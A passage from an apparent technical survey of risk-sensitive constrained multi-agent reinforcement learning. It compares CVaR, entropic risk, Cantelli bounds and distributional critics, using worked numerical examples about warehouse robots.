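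CVaR can also be defined as a worst case over probabilities, and *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition to build a learning algorithm. Suppose an opponent can change the probabilities of outcomes, multiplying each by at most 1/α. CVaR is the highest mean cost the opponent can produce. At α = 0.2, the opponent can raise the chance of a bad shift from 10% to 50%, which again gives a mean cost of 50. A low CVaR therefore also means that the team's mean cost stays low when its designer has misjudged the probabilities, as long as no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the designer assumed.

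Entropic risk counts every episode, with a weight that grows exponentially with its cost. In the example, the measure is 55 at β = 0.05 and 6.5 at the risk-seeking setting β = −0.01. For small β, it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Unlike α, β depends on the units of cost. If the sensor switches from seconds to tenths of a second, the designer has to divide β by ten. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that this parameter is often difficult to choose.

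The mean plus k standard deviations counts variation on both sides of the mean, so it can rise even when costs only fall. Suppose every shift has a cost of 10, which gives a score of 10 for any k. If one shift in ten instead has a cost of 0, the mean falls to 9 and σ rises to 3, so with k = 2 the score rises to 15. Researchers call a risk measure *coherent* if it meets a set of conditions that rule out faults of this kind. CVaR is coherent, but McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not.

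Cumulative prospect theory comes from research on how people choose between gambles. The function u reshapes the size of each outcome, and w reshapes the probabilities, typically raising small ones and lowering large ones. The full theory also has a reference point, say 25 seconds of contact. Costs above it count as losses and costs below it as gains, each with its own u and w, and losses weigh more than gains. If all these functions leave their inputs unchanged, the result is the mean minus the reference point, which ranks policies as the mean does. Ghaemi, Kebriaei and Ramezani Moghaddam (2024), in *Risk-sensitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning In Network Aggregative Markov Games*, apply the theory to non-cooperative agents and recommend it where agents have to model human preferences. It is less convincing as a safety target, because although extra weight on rare accidents may be useful,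 there is no obvious reason for warehouse robots to copy people's tendency to underweight common ones.

### What α and β mean from one paper to the next

Here α is always the fraction of episodes in the tail, so a smaller α means more caution. β multiplies cost in the entropic formula, and a positive β makes the objective risk-averse.

Papers often reverse both. Chow and colleagues use α for a confidence level, so their α = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. McCarthy and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their definition averages the worst α of outcomes, but their training formula averages everything above the α quantile, which is the worst 1 − α. In the running example with α = 0.1, the definition gives 100 and the training formula gives 11. Someone who uses the training formula with a small α will therefore train a nearly risk-neutral team while believing it is very cautious.

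The sign of β flips when a paper applies the entropic formula to reward, because a positive β then gives extra weight to the best episodes. Papers also use the same letters for different quantities. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses β for the cost budget and α for a bonus on random behaviour.

### One training round with a tail critic

Keswani and colleagues describe a full CVaR training loop for a single agent. The loop builds on soft actor-critic, which stores past experience in a buffer, reuses it many times and gives the policy a small reward for staying random.

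A *distributional critic* predicts the distribution of future costs, whereas the baseline's cost critic predicts only the mean. The critic in Tetteh and Fleming's own controller returns 16 quantiles, the highest of which represents the sixteenth of possible futures with the highest cost. Keswani and colleagues use an implicit quantile network, which takes the quantile level as an extra input and can therefore return any quantile.

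The critic learns its quantiles by *quantile regression*. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ × (target − prediction) if the prediction is too low,

(1 − τ) × (prediction − target) if it is too high.

At τ = 0.95, an underestimate is penalized 19 times as heavily as an equal overestimate, so the prediction settles where about 5% of targets lie above it. Suppose that, from some state, nine in ten futures have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 100. A prediction q between 0 and 100 has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × q + 0.1 × 0.95 × (100 − q) = 9.5 − 0.05q, which is lowest at q = 100. At τ = 0.8, the average loss is 8 + 0.1q, which is lowest at q = 0. These are the correct 95% and 80% quantiles. The algorithm forms its targets by adding the cost of the current step to the discounted quantiles that the critic predicts for the next state, so it doesn't have to wait until the end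 of the shift. In practice, it also squares small errors, which smooths the learning.

The algorithm then averages the worst quantiles to estimate the CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming average the top 4 of 16, which corresponds to α = 0.25, although they evaluate the finished policies at α = 0.1. Sixteen quantiles can't represent α = 0.01, because the highest one covers the worst 6% of outcomes.

Next, the algorithm updates the actor, the network that holds the policy, to maximise

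predicted reward + randomness bonus − λ × predicted CVaR of cost.

Suppose entering the corridor now is worth 5 points of reward, with a mean cost of 2 and a tail cost of 20, while waiting is worth 4 points, with a mean cost of 2 and a tail cost of 4. If λ = 0.1 and we ignore the bonus, a mean critic scores entering at 4.8 and waiting at 3.8. A tail critic scores them at 3.0 and 3.6, so a robot trained with it learns to wait.

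The multiplier follows the same rule as in the baseline, with the tail in place of the mean:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (CVaR of recent episode costs − d)).

For the 90 quiet shifts and 10 bad ones, with a budget of 25 and η = 0.02, the baseline's rule lowers λ by 0.3, while the CVaR rule raises it by 1.5. Keswani and colleagues compute the CVaR from recorded episodes instead of using the critic's estimate, as Zhao and colleagues do for the mean. The result depends heavily on the number of recorded episodes. In one variant that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the multiplier was updated from the last ten episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode.

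Their own controller uses a fixed λ, set by hand for each task, after a varying multiplier was unstable in a single trial run. The values range from 0.06 to 30 because rewards are in the tens on some tasks and in the thousands on others. Fixed weights still depend on the scale of the rewards when the objective includes CVaR.

For a team of agents, training looks much like MAPPO-Lagrangian with a different cost critic. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, WCMASAC. Like MAPPO-Lagrangian, it updates agents one at a time and gives each agent its own cost limit and Lagrange multiplier, but it uses a distributional cost critic.

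Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is off by at most δ/√α. That is about 3δ at α = 0.1 and 10δ at α = 0.01. They compare this with the bound on CVaR that follows from limiting the mean. Since costs are never negative, a mean of 25 guarantees only that the CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 250. Guaranteeing a CVaR of at most 25 through the mean alone would require limiting the mean to 2.5.

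### WCSAC's Gaussian critic

Learning a whole list of quantiles takes work, and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) began with something simpler. As *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, recounts, its critic predicts only the mean m and variance v of future cost, and treats that cost as normally distributed. The CVaR then has a closed form:

CVaR_α = m + k·√v, where k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its quantile function. This is the mean-plus-deviation measure with k set by α, and k falls from 1.75 at α = 0.1 to 0 at α = 1. The actor's penalty and the multiplier work as before.

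An earlier method, *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), uses a Gaussian critic for speed, because training computes a CVaR for every stored experience at every update. It also trains one policy for all levels of caution by drawing a new α at random for each episode, which multiplies the number of CVaR calculations. It treats the Gaussian's thin tails as acceptable because the penalty for a collision is bounded.

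Even when costs are bounded, the Gaussian formula for CVaR can be inaccurate if outcomes fall into two clusters. For the 90 quiet shifts and 10 bad ones, it gives 10 + 1.75 × 30, or about 63, when the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If one shift in a hundred costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the mean is again 10 and the worst tenth averages 100, but the formula gives 185.

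WCSAC's critic uses a normal distribution to model the cost that follows a given action in a given state. That cost may be closer to normally distributed than the cost of a whole episode, for which the approximation can be very inaccurate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) fitted normal distributions to the episode costs of trained policies on two simulated robot tasks. The fitted distributions understated the chance of exceeding the cost limit by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million. A later version of WCSAC replaced the normal distribution with quantile regression.

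### The auxiliary threshold

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to write CVaR that needs neither a distributional critic nor an assumption about the shape of the costs:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of [ ν + (1/α) × E[max(C − ν, 0)] ].

Here ν is a threshold, and the expectation measures how far costs exceed it on average. In the running example with α = 0.2, the bracket equals 50 + 0.5ν for any ν between 0 and 100, so it is lowest at ν = 0, where it gives the correct value of 50. The (1 − α) quantile always minimizes the bracket. Any other ν gives a value at least as high, so a badly chosen threshold can only make a CVaR constraint stricter, at least when the expectation is exact.

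Chow and colleagues train the policy, the threshold ν and the multiplier λ together. The threshold rises when more than a fraction α of episodes exceed it and falls when fewer do. An episode with total cost C adds a penalty of (λ/α) × max(C − ν, 0), which is zero if C is below the threshold. They prove that the procedure converges to a locally optimal policy, one that small changes can't improve.

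Cheng (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied an older algorithm of the same family, in which the policy, threshold and multiplier all change at different speeds. That algorithm uses one table of cost estimates both to rank actions and to update the multiplier. The two uses agree in the limit but conflict during any finite training run, so Cheng updates the multiplier from a buffer of recorded returns, much as Keswani and colleagues do. The improved learner, which controls all agents centrally, passed its tests with one and two agents but stalled in every run with three. The size of the table and the variance of the total cost both contributed. If each agent has 10 possible situations and 4 actions, the table needs 40 entries for one agent, 1,600 for two and 64,000 for three.

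### Few episodes inform the tail

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard CVaR policy gradient discards most of its data. At α = 0.05, only 5 episodes in a batch of 100 provide information about the tail. The other 95 are used only to estimate the threshold. An update based on 100 tail episodes therefore requires 2,000 episodes in total.

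Distributional critics learn from every stored step, but their top quantiles still depend on rare, high-cost steps. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each training batch from the tenth of stored steps with the highest cost. This gives the critic more high-cost examples, but it may also inflate the predicted tail when the same action only sometimes causes contact.

Greenberg and colleagues intervene earlier, by changing which episodes are run. Their sampler learns which conditions produce bad outcomes, runs more episodes under those conditions, and reweights the results to correct for the change. If it could sample perfectly from the tail, the noise in the updates would fall enough to offset the loss of data. The method requires control over the conditions. A simulator can easily produce more wet floors, but it has no setting that produces more of the bad shifts caused by two robots making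 unlucky choices at the same moment.

Running more episodes doesn't always make tail estimates reliable. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *SteinGate* that every policy update shifts the distribution of costs, so tail estimates go out of date while the algorithm is still collecting data for them. In a team, the partners' updates also shift the distribution.

Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the tail at all. Cantelli's inequality bounds the chance of a high cost using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ:

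P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²), for any x > 0.

Setting x = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the constraint

μ + k·σ ≤ d, where k = √(1/α − 1).

This looks like WCSAC's formula, but the multiple has to cover every distribution with that mean and deviation, so it is much larger.

| α | k for a Gaussian CVaR | k for Cantelli |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
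| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.00 |

For the 90 quiet shifts and 10 bad ones, Cantelli's version at α = 0.1 gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, which equals the CVaR. For most distributions it is higher than the CVaR. A team that satisfies the constraint is therefore also tail-safe, if the estimates of μ and σ are right.

Cantelli estimates can be less noisy than CVaR estimates. Tangri and Calliess show that, under some regularity assumptions, the relative variance of a CVaR estimate scales as 1/(αN) and that of a Cantelli estimate as 1/(fN), where N is the number of episodes and f is the share of them with any cost. If the robots touch something in half of all shifts and α = 0.02, the Cantelli term is smaller by a factor of 25. In the running example f is only 0.1, so at α = 0.1 the two terms are equal and Cantelli has no advantage in noise.

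Canary extends the single-agent trust-region method on which MACPO is modelled, but its policies can be more cautious than required. On a simulated four-legged robot with a limited battery, the designers allowed 2% of episodes to exceed the battery limit. Canary's policies exceeded it in 0.2% of episodes and earned a reward of 81. A trust-region method with a CVaR constraint earned 123 but exceeded the limit in 3.8% of episodes.

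SteinGate, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, replaces the sharp cut-off of a quantile with a smooth function h(C), which rises gradually as the cost approaches the budget. The constraint is that E[h(C)] stays below a small number. Because violations are rare, even this average is hard to estimate directly, so the algorithm bounds it by comparing recent costs with a reference distribution that the designer specifies:

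upper bound = E[h(C)] under the reference + weight × distance from the reference.

The algorithm first divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The distance has three parts: how far the share of zero-cost episodes has fallen below the reference, how far the share of over-budget episodes has risen above it, and a Stein discrepancy, a statistic that compares the shape of the costs in between. For example, if the reference has 50% zero-cost episodes and 5% over budget, and a recent batch has 45% and 8%, the first two parts contribute 0.05 and 0.03. If the upper bound is small enough, the algorithm uses the next update to increase reward. Otherwise it uses the update only to reduce cost, like MACPO's repair step.

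SteinGate works with batches as small as 8 episodes. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, 99% of its episodes late in training stayed within budget, compared with 26% for the mean-cost method it uses for its updates, although the within-budget episodes of the mean-cost method earned about twice as much reward. Capping costs at 1 is a limitation, however, because a shift with 26 seconds of contact then counts the same as one with 1,000. Like a limit on a quantile, SteinGate therefore controls how often the robots exceed the budget but does not directly control by how much.

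### Ignoring the episodes that went well

Training on the worst episodes can also stop an agent from learning successful strategies. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes a guard post, where a guard takes an average of 32 points in 20% of episodes. The long route has the best CVaR, although the short route has the best average score.

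A learner that trains on the worst 5% of returns never learns to take the long route, although its objective favors that route. The worst episodes in a batch are those in which the agent meets a guard or fails to find the goal. Episodes that take the long route do comparatively well, so the algorithm discards them. The problem is worse early in training, when the agent reaches neither the guard nor the goal in 90% of episodes and all of these get the same low return. When more than a fraction α of episodes tie for the lowest return, a small change in the policy leaves the CVaR unchanged, so the learning signal is zero. With batches of 400, α = 0.05 and a quarter of episodes tied, Greenberg and colleagues estimate that the chance of escaping this plateau within a million updates is below one in ten million.

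One remedy is to start with α = 1, which is ordinary risk-neutral training, and lower α gradually, so that the agent has already found the goal by the time only the worst outcomes count. Meanwhile, a sampler supplies difficult conditions so that the agent doesn't come to rely too heavily on the short route.

This analysis concerns the CVaR of return. When cost is separate from reward, the reward critic still learns from every episode, which ought to help. But McCarthy and colleagues tested WCSAC in a grid version of the same maze and found that it could also get stuck, taking neither route when the guard appeared rarely enough. They think its critic overestimated the cost of the long route. If so, the agent would have avoided that route and never collected the data needed to correct the estimate.

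Their method, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), gives the agent a separate policy for exploring. It trains several critics from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Disagreement is a sign of too little data, whereas the spread of quantiles within one critic reflects chance in the environment. The exploring policy chooses actions to maximise

(mean reward estimate + bonus for disagreement) − λ × (mean tail-cost estimate − discount for disagreement).

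Suppose three critics estimate the tail cost of a detour as 10, 30 and 50. The mean is 30, which is over a budget of 25. Subtracting one standard deviation gives about 14, so the exploring policy treats the detour as within budget and is more likely to try it. With more data, the critics should converge and the amount subtracted should shrink. This adjustment affects only which actions the agent tries during training, and the deployed policy learns from the unadjusted estimates. Still, some of the trials it encourages will have a cost as high as the highest estimate, which matters little in a simulator but can cause damage with real robots.

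### The tail at one moment and the tail of the shift

Even a perfect distributional critic measures a different tail from the one the budget limits. The critic predicts discounted cost from the current state onwards, whereas Tetteh and Fleming define tail safety in terms of the undiscounted cost of whole episodes.

A CVaR penalty computed separately in each state can reduce to the expected-cost penalty, even when the CVaR over whole shifts is high. Suppose one shift in ten begins with a flooded corridor and costs 100, and the others cost nothing. Over whole shifts, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. But a critic that can detect the water predicts, from the start of the shift, a cost of 100 with certainty if there is a flood and 0 otherwise. In each state, all its quantiles are equal, so the tail cost equals the mean cost and the actor faces the same penalty as under the expected-cost baseline.

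The 100 does affect a multiplier that responds to recorded episodes, but only by raising λ in every state, which makes the robots more cautious on dry days too. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, which use a new hazard layout in every episode, have a somewhat similar structure.

The critic also has no memory, so it makes the same prediction for a team that has used 24 of its 25 seconds of contact and a team in the same position that has used none, although only the first is about to exceed its budget.

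### Plans that stop looking optimal midway

A plan can be the best one for the CVaR of the whole shift and still look wrong halfway through. Suppose the floor is dry in nine shifts out of ten, with no cost. In the tenth it is wet, and the robots have two options:

- drive slowly, for a certain cost of 60;
- drive normally, for a cost of 40 with probability 0.8 and 120 with probability 0.2.

At the start of the shift, with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of shifts are exactly the wet ones. The CVaR is therefore the mean cost of a wet shift, which is 60 for driving slowly and 56 for driving normally, so the best plan is to drive normally if the floor is wet. But if the robots apply the same rule to the rest of the shift once the floor is wet, the worst tenth of outcomes costs 60 for driving slowly and 120 for driving normally, so they drive slowly instead. This change of plan is called *time inconsistency*,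 and it doesn't occur when the objective is the mean cost.

The way the opponent changes the probabilities explains what went wrong. At the start, it uses its whole allowance to multiply the probability of a wet floor by 10. It can't distort anything that happens afterwards, so the right risk level in the wet state is α = 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives the ordinary mean. Al Maruf and colleagues build on a general version of this rule, in which the risk level at the next state is the current one multiplied by the opponent's factor for that state. Their agents learn a separate value for each combination of state, action and risk level, and neighbouring agents exchange estimates until they agree. As written, however, their update fixes the next action before the agent sees the next state. At α = 1 the update should reduce to ordinary Q-learning, but it doesn't, because Q-learning lets the next action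 depend on the next state. Their claim that it converges to the optimal values is therefore doubtful.

Another solution is to apply the risk measure at every step to the next step's score, so that plans never reverse. The prospect-theory algorithm of Ghaemi and colleagues is nested in this way. With CVaR, though, nesting compounds the caution. If each second of a 1,000-second shift carries an independent 10% chance of contact, the worst tenth of shifts average about 117 seconds of contact. A nested CVaR at α = 0.1 gives 1,000 seconds, because it assumes contact in every second.

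Entropic risk avoids the problem when costs are undiscounted, because exp(β × total cost) is a factor for past costs multiplied by a factor for future costs. The past factor is the same for every option still open, so it doesn't affect their ranking. However, the designer has to choose β, which is harder to explain to a warehouse manager than "the worst tenth of shifts".

Most practical responses add information to the state. Chow and colleagues add the running total of cost. For a given threshold ν, the penalty max(C − ν, 0) depends only on the final total C, so a robot that tracks the running total has all the information it needs to carry out the original plan. In the wet-floor example, the threshold can be 0, and driving normally then remains the better choice after the floor turns out to be wet. Canary also needs the running total, because its variance estimate uses the square of the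 total cost, and another second of contact increases that square more when the robots have already accumulated a high cost.

Sauté RL, one of the approaches that Tetteh and Fleming tested, adds the remaining fraction of the cost budget to the agent's state. The fraction starts at 1 and falls by c/d at each step, where c is the step's cost and d is the budget. While the fraction is below zero, a penalty replaces the reward. The method aims to keep practically every episode within budget, which is stricter than requiring a safe tail. Because its state includes the remaining budget, the agent can behave differently with 1 second of contact left than with 25.

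These additions create a communication problem for a team. Under decentralised execution, a robot can count its own scrapes but not the contact its partners make out of its sight, and the shared running total includes both. Unless the robots broadcast their costs during the shift, each one has to estimate how much of the team's budget is left.

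## What each objective rewards and punishes: an example with numbers

This invented example shows how the choice of measure changes what a team learns. Two warehouse robots can follow one of three joint policies, called A, B and C.

- **A:** The robots slow down and squeeze past each other in the corridor. They earn 100 points a shift, and the squeezing always costs 12 seconds of contact.
- **B:** The robots drive at full speed and also earn 100 points. In 95% of shifts they never touch, but in the other 5% they jam, at a cost of 200.
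- **C:** The robots stand still beside the packing tables and hand over what they already carry. They earn 10 points and touch nothing.

| Measure of episode cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 12 | 100 | 0 |
| Entropic risk at β = 0.02 | 12 | about 65 | 0 |
| Entropic risk at β = −0.02 | 12 | about 2.5 | 0 |

A's cost never varies, so every measure gives 12. B's mean is 0.05 × 200 = 10, slightly lower than A's.

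B's CVaR is 100 because the worst tenth of its shifts consists of the 5% that jam and another 5% that have zero cost. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) distinguishes CVaR from the average of all costs at or above the 90% quantile, which for B is only 10. If a programmer used that average by mistake, B would score better than A, and a team meant to be risk-averse would learn to jam the corridor.

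For the entropic measure at β = 0.02, a jam has a weight of exp(0.02 × 200), or about 54.6, and a quiet shift has a weight of 1, so the result is 50 × ln(0.95 + 0.05 × 54.6), or about 65. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes entropic risk as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is worth as much as the gamble. A designer with β = 0.02 would therefore accept a steady cost of up to about 65 per shift to avoid B. At β = −0.02, a jam has a weight of 0.018, and the designer would give up B only for a steady cost below about 2.5.

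It takes very little risk aversion to prefer A. B's CVaR is 10/α for any α of at least 0.05, so it exceeds 12 once α falls below 0.83. Under the entropic measure, A becomes the better choice once β rises above about 0.0019, a tenth of the value in the table.

### Choosing with a penalty weight

Suppose the designer scores each policy by its reward minus a weight times one of these measures.

| Measure in the penalty | A, weight 1 | B, weight 1 | C, weight 1 | A, weight 8 | B, weight 8 | C, weight 8 |
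|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88 | **90** | 10 | 4 | **20** | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | **88** | 0 | 10 | 4 | −700 | **10** |
| Entropic, β = 0.02 | **88** | 35 | 10 | 4 | −421 | **10** |
| Entropic, β = −0.02 | 88 | **97.5** | 10 | 4 | **80** | 10 |

At weight 1, the expected-cost team learns B, which scores 2 points higher than A. The risk-seeking team also learns B, which scores 9.5 points higher than A under its objective. Both risk-averse teams learn A, and under CVaR even standing still scores higher than B.

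A designer who dislikes the jams might raise the weight on mean cost to 8. The expected-cost team still learns B, and A drops to last place because the higher weight increases its disadvantage in the mean from 2 points to 16. At a weight of 9, the team switches to C and stops working. No positive weight on the mean leads to A.

Under CVaR, the team learns A at any positive weight below 7.5 and C at any weight above that. The team that weights tail cost at 8 is therefore safe but does no useful work. This is because of the weight, since a lower one would have kept the team working with the same attitude to risk. The risk-seeking team learns B until the weight reaches about 36.

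The weight sets how much reward the team will give up to reduce cost, and the risk attitude determines which of two cost distributions counts as worse. A risk-averse team can still choose B, despite its jams, if the weight is small enough. If B earned 101 points instead of 100 and the weight on CVaR were 0.01, B would score 100 and A would score 99.88. WCMASAC, the multi-agent method described in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separates the weight from the risk attitude by making the risk level a different parameter from the multiplier.

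The table computes the entropic measure and then multiplies it by the weight. Multiplying each episode's cost by the weight before computing the measure would also change the risk attitude, because entropic risk depends on the scale of the outcomes, as *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) points out. With β = 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 inside the exponential, the team ranks policies as if β were 0.001. B then counts as a steady cost of about 11 and beats A. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because doubling every cost doubles the CVaR.

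Squaring the total cost could make an expected-cost team risk-averse. A 5% chance of a cost of 200 would then count as 200² × 0.05 = 2,000, while a certain cost of 12 would count as only 12² = 144. The training signal would have to depend on how much contact has already occurred, because the robots' cost arrives one second at a time and squaring each second's cost of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this. If two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, the total under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. Redesigning the reward for each state and action therefore can't reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utility functions, including the exponential one behind entropic risk. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all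 practical methods satisfy. It also assumes a fixed set of states, so it doesn't rule out methods that add the running total of cost to the state.

Skalse and Abate require the new reward to rank all policies correctly. They show that if only the best policy has to match, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. For instance, a designer could reward the robots directly for slowing down in the corridor. But the designer would have to know in advance that A is the right policy, and the purpose of training was to find the right policy.

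The distinction between penalty weight and risk attitude matters less when a policy with almost no cost also earns plenty of reward. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on two simulated running tasks. They held the weight fixed, at 25 on one task and 30 on the other, and changed the penalty from the worst quarter of predicted costs to the mean. Every policy was tail-safe under either penalty, with costs averaging at most about 1 in the worst tenth of episodes. Costs therefore varied too little for the risk attitude to have much effect.

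### Choosing with a budget

With a budget, the robots maximise reward among the policies that the budget permits.

| Budget | Permitted policies | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | A, B, C | A and B tie |
| Mean cost at most 11 | B, C | B |
| CVaR at most 25 | A, C | A |
| CVaR at most 11 | C | C |

A mean budget of 25 doesn't distinguish A from B, because both stay within it and earn 100 points. Which one the robots learn may depend only on the random numbers at the start of training. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) makes the same argument with two policies whose costs have equal means but different variances.

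Tightening the mean budget to 11 makes matters worse, because it excludes the steady policy and keeps the one that jams. A CVaR budget of 25 excludes the policy that jams and keeps the steady one. A CVaR budget can also be too tight, since a budget of 11 leaves only C.

Policies like B occur in practice. *BCPPO* (2026) compares a tail-aware single-agent method with several others, and in its experiments 18 of 175 trained policies met the mean budget but had a CVaR above it.

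A low enough mean budget does control the tail. Suppose a dispatcher randomly chooses B or C for the robots each morning. Under a mean budget of 5, the best mixture uses B on half the days. It earns 55 points on average and has a CVaR of 50, because jams are half as frequent as under B alone but just as long. To bring the CVaR down to 25, the dispatcher must use B on only a quarter of the days, which lowers the mean cost to 2.5 and the average reward to 32.5. Under a CVaR budget of 25, the robots could instead follow A every day and earn 100.

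How much reward is lost by setting a low mean budget depends on which other policies are available. Tetteh and Fleming trained a mean-cost method with targets below the real budget of 25, using one training run per setting. On one running task, a target of 10 gave a tail-safe policy that earned about 40% less reward than their own tail-penalised controller. On another, a target of 5 gave a tail-safe policy that earned slightly more.

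Replacing weights with budgets can produce some policies that no weight produces, but A isn't one of them. *Position* gives the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. Any weight below 1 leads to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to 0, which is needlessly strict. Only the constrained problem has its solution in between. A earns the same as B and has a higher mean cost, so no objective based on mean reward and mean cost can prefer it, and a designer who wants A has to change the measure.

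### Whether the operator can absorb a jam

Over 1,000 shifts, A causes exactly 12,000 seconds of contact and B causes 10,000 on average. If every second of contact adds the same amount to the repair bill, and the operator can always pay, then under A the operator pays to repair the damage from about 2,000 more seconds of contact and gets no extra deliveries. There is still a chance that B causes more contact than A. If shifts are independent, that chance is 5% after one shift, 40% after 10, 23% after 100 and 7% after 1,000.

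Economists disagree about whether repetition is a good reason to accept a gamble. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, called it a fallacy to refuse a single favourable bet but accept a long series of them because the results will average out. Over more shifts, the standard deviation of B's total cost shrinks relative to the total but grows in absolute terms, from 44 for one shift to about 1,380 for 1,000. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, replied that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets can be consistent with expected utility theory.

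Repetition affects the two risk-averse measures differently. Entropic risks of independent shifts add up, so at β = 0.02 a thousand shifts of B count as a cost of about 65,000, and repetition never makes B acceptable. Repetition does help B under CVaR. The worst tenth of 1,000-shift totals under B average about 12,500, just above A's 12,000, and beyond roughly 1,500 shifts B has the lower CVaR. A designer who applies CVaR to each shift separately will get A however long the robots work. A is the right choice if the operator must be able to absorb each shift's loss separately, but an expensive one if only the total annual cost matters. Running many teams at once can pool losses in a similar way.

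The case for B assumes that the robots can work again the morning after a jam. If a jam wrecks them, they last 20 shifts on average under B and have a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, while the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

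Baumann and colleagues use this example to argue against optimizing the expected value, but the problem comes partly from averaging over single trips. If we count the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes, the direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, and the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. In the warehouse, with a weight of 1 on mean cost, A has the higher expected total by the second shift, at 176 against 175.5. A risk-neutral designer who looks beyond one shift would therefore also choose A. This effect often doesn't show up in training, because the episode ends with the shift and every new episode starts with working robots.

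A longer horizon doesn't help when losses compound, even if no single loss is total. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, a player starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% or losing 40%. The mean grows by 5% a round because of a few rare, enormous wins, but the most likely result shrinks by about 5% a round, and all ten simulated players ended up with almost nothing. A warehouse operator is in a similar position if each jam leaves fewer robots to earn the money for repairs.

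Even an operator who can absorb every jam needs accurate estimates of how often jams happen and how much contact they cause. B's advantage disappears if a jam causes 240 seconds of contact instead of 200, or if jams happen in 6% of shifts instead of 5%. After 100 test shifts, the estimated jam rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point takes about 1,900 shifts. If the original figures are right, choosing A adds 2 seconds of contact per shift on average, whereas choosing B adds 8 if the true jam rate is 10%.

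## Individual risk, team risk and pooled losses

The operator of a warehouse with many pairs of robots may have a cost budget for the whole fleet. A budget for mean cost is easy to divide among the pairs, but one for tail cost is much harder because the fleet's tail cost depends on whether the pairs have high-cost shifts at the same time.

### Adding up costs across pairs

The mean of a total is the sum of the means:

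E[C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ] = E[C₁] + E[C₂] + … + E[Cₙ].

This holds whether the pairs jam independently, all at once or never in the same shift. If the fleet has 100 pairs and a mean budget of 2,500, the designer can give each pair a budget of 25 and test the pairs one at a time. If every pair meets its budget and the pairs don't get in each other's way, the fleet will meet its budget too.

The tail of the pooled cost depends on how the pairs' failures are linked. Suppose two pairs follow policy B, and each jams in 5% of shifts at a cost of 200. Each pair's own cost has a 95% quantile of 0 and a CVaR of 200 at α = 0.05.

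| When the two pairs jam | Mean of total cost | 95% quantile of total | CVaR of total at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same shift | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Independently | 20 | 200 | 210 |
| Always in the same shift | 20 | 0 | 400 |

The CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs, which is 400 here. A designer can therefore split a CVaR budget among the pairs, and the fleet will stay within it if each pair stays within its share, though the shares may be far too strict. A quantile budget can't be safely split this way, because the quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Each pair has a 95% quantile of 0, but two independent pairs together have a 95% quantile of 200. In the most dangerous case, when both pairs always jam together, the combined quantile is 0 again.

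For larger fleets, it is easier to compare the average cost per pair, here with α = 0.1.

| Pairs following B | Mean per pair | CVaR per pair, independent jams | CVaR per pair, all jam together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.5 | 100 |

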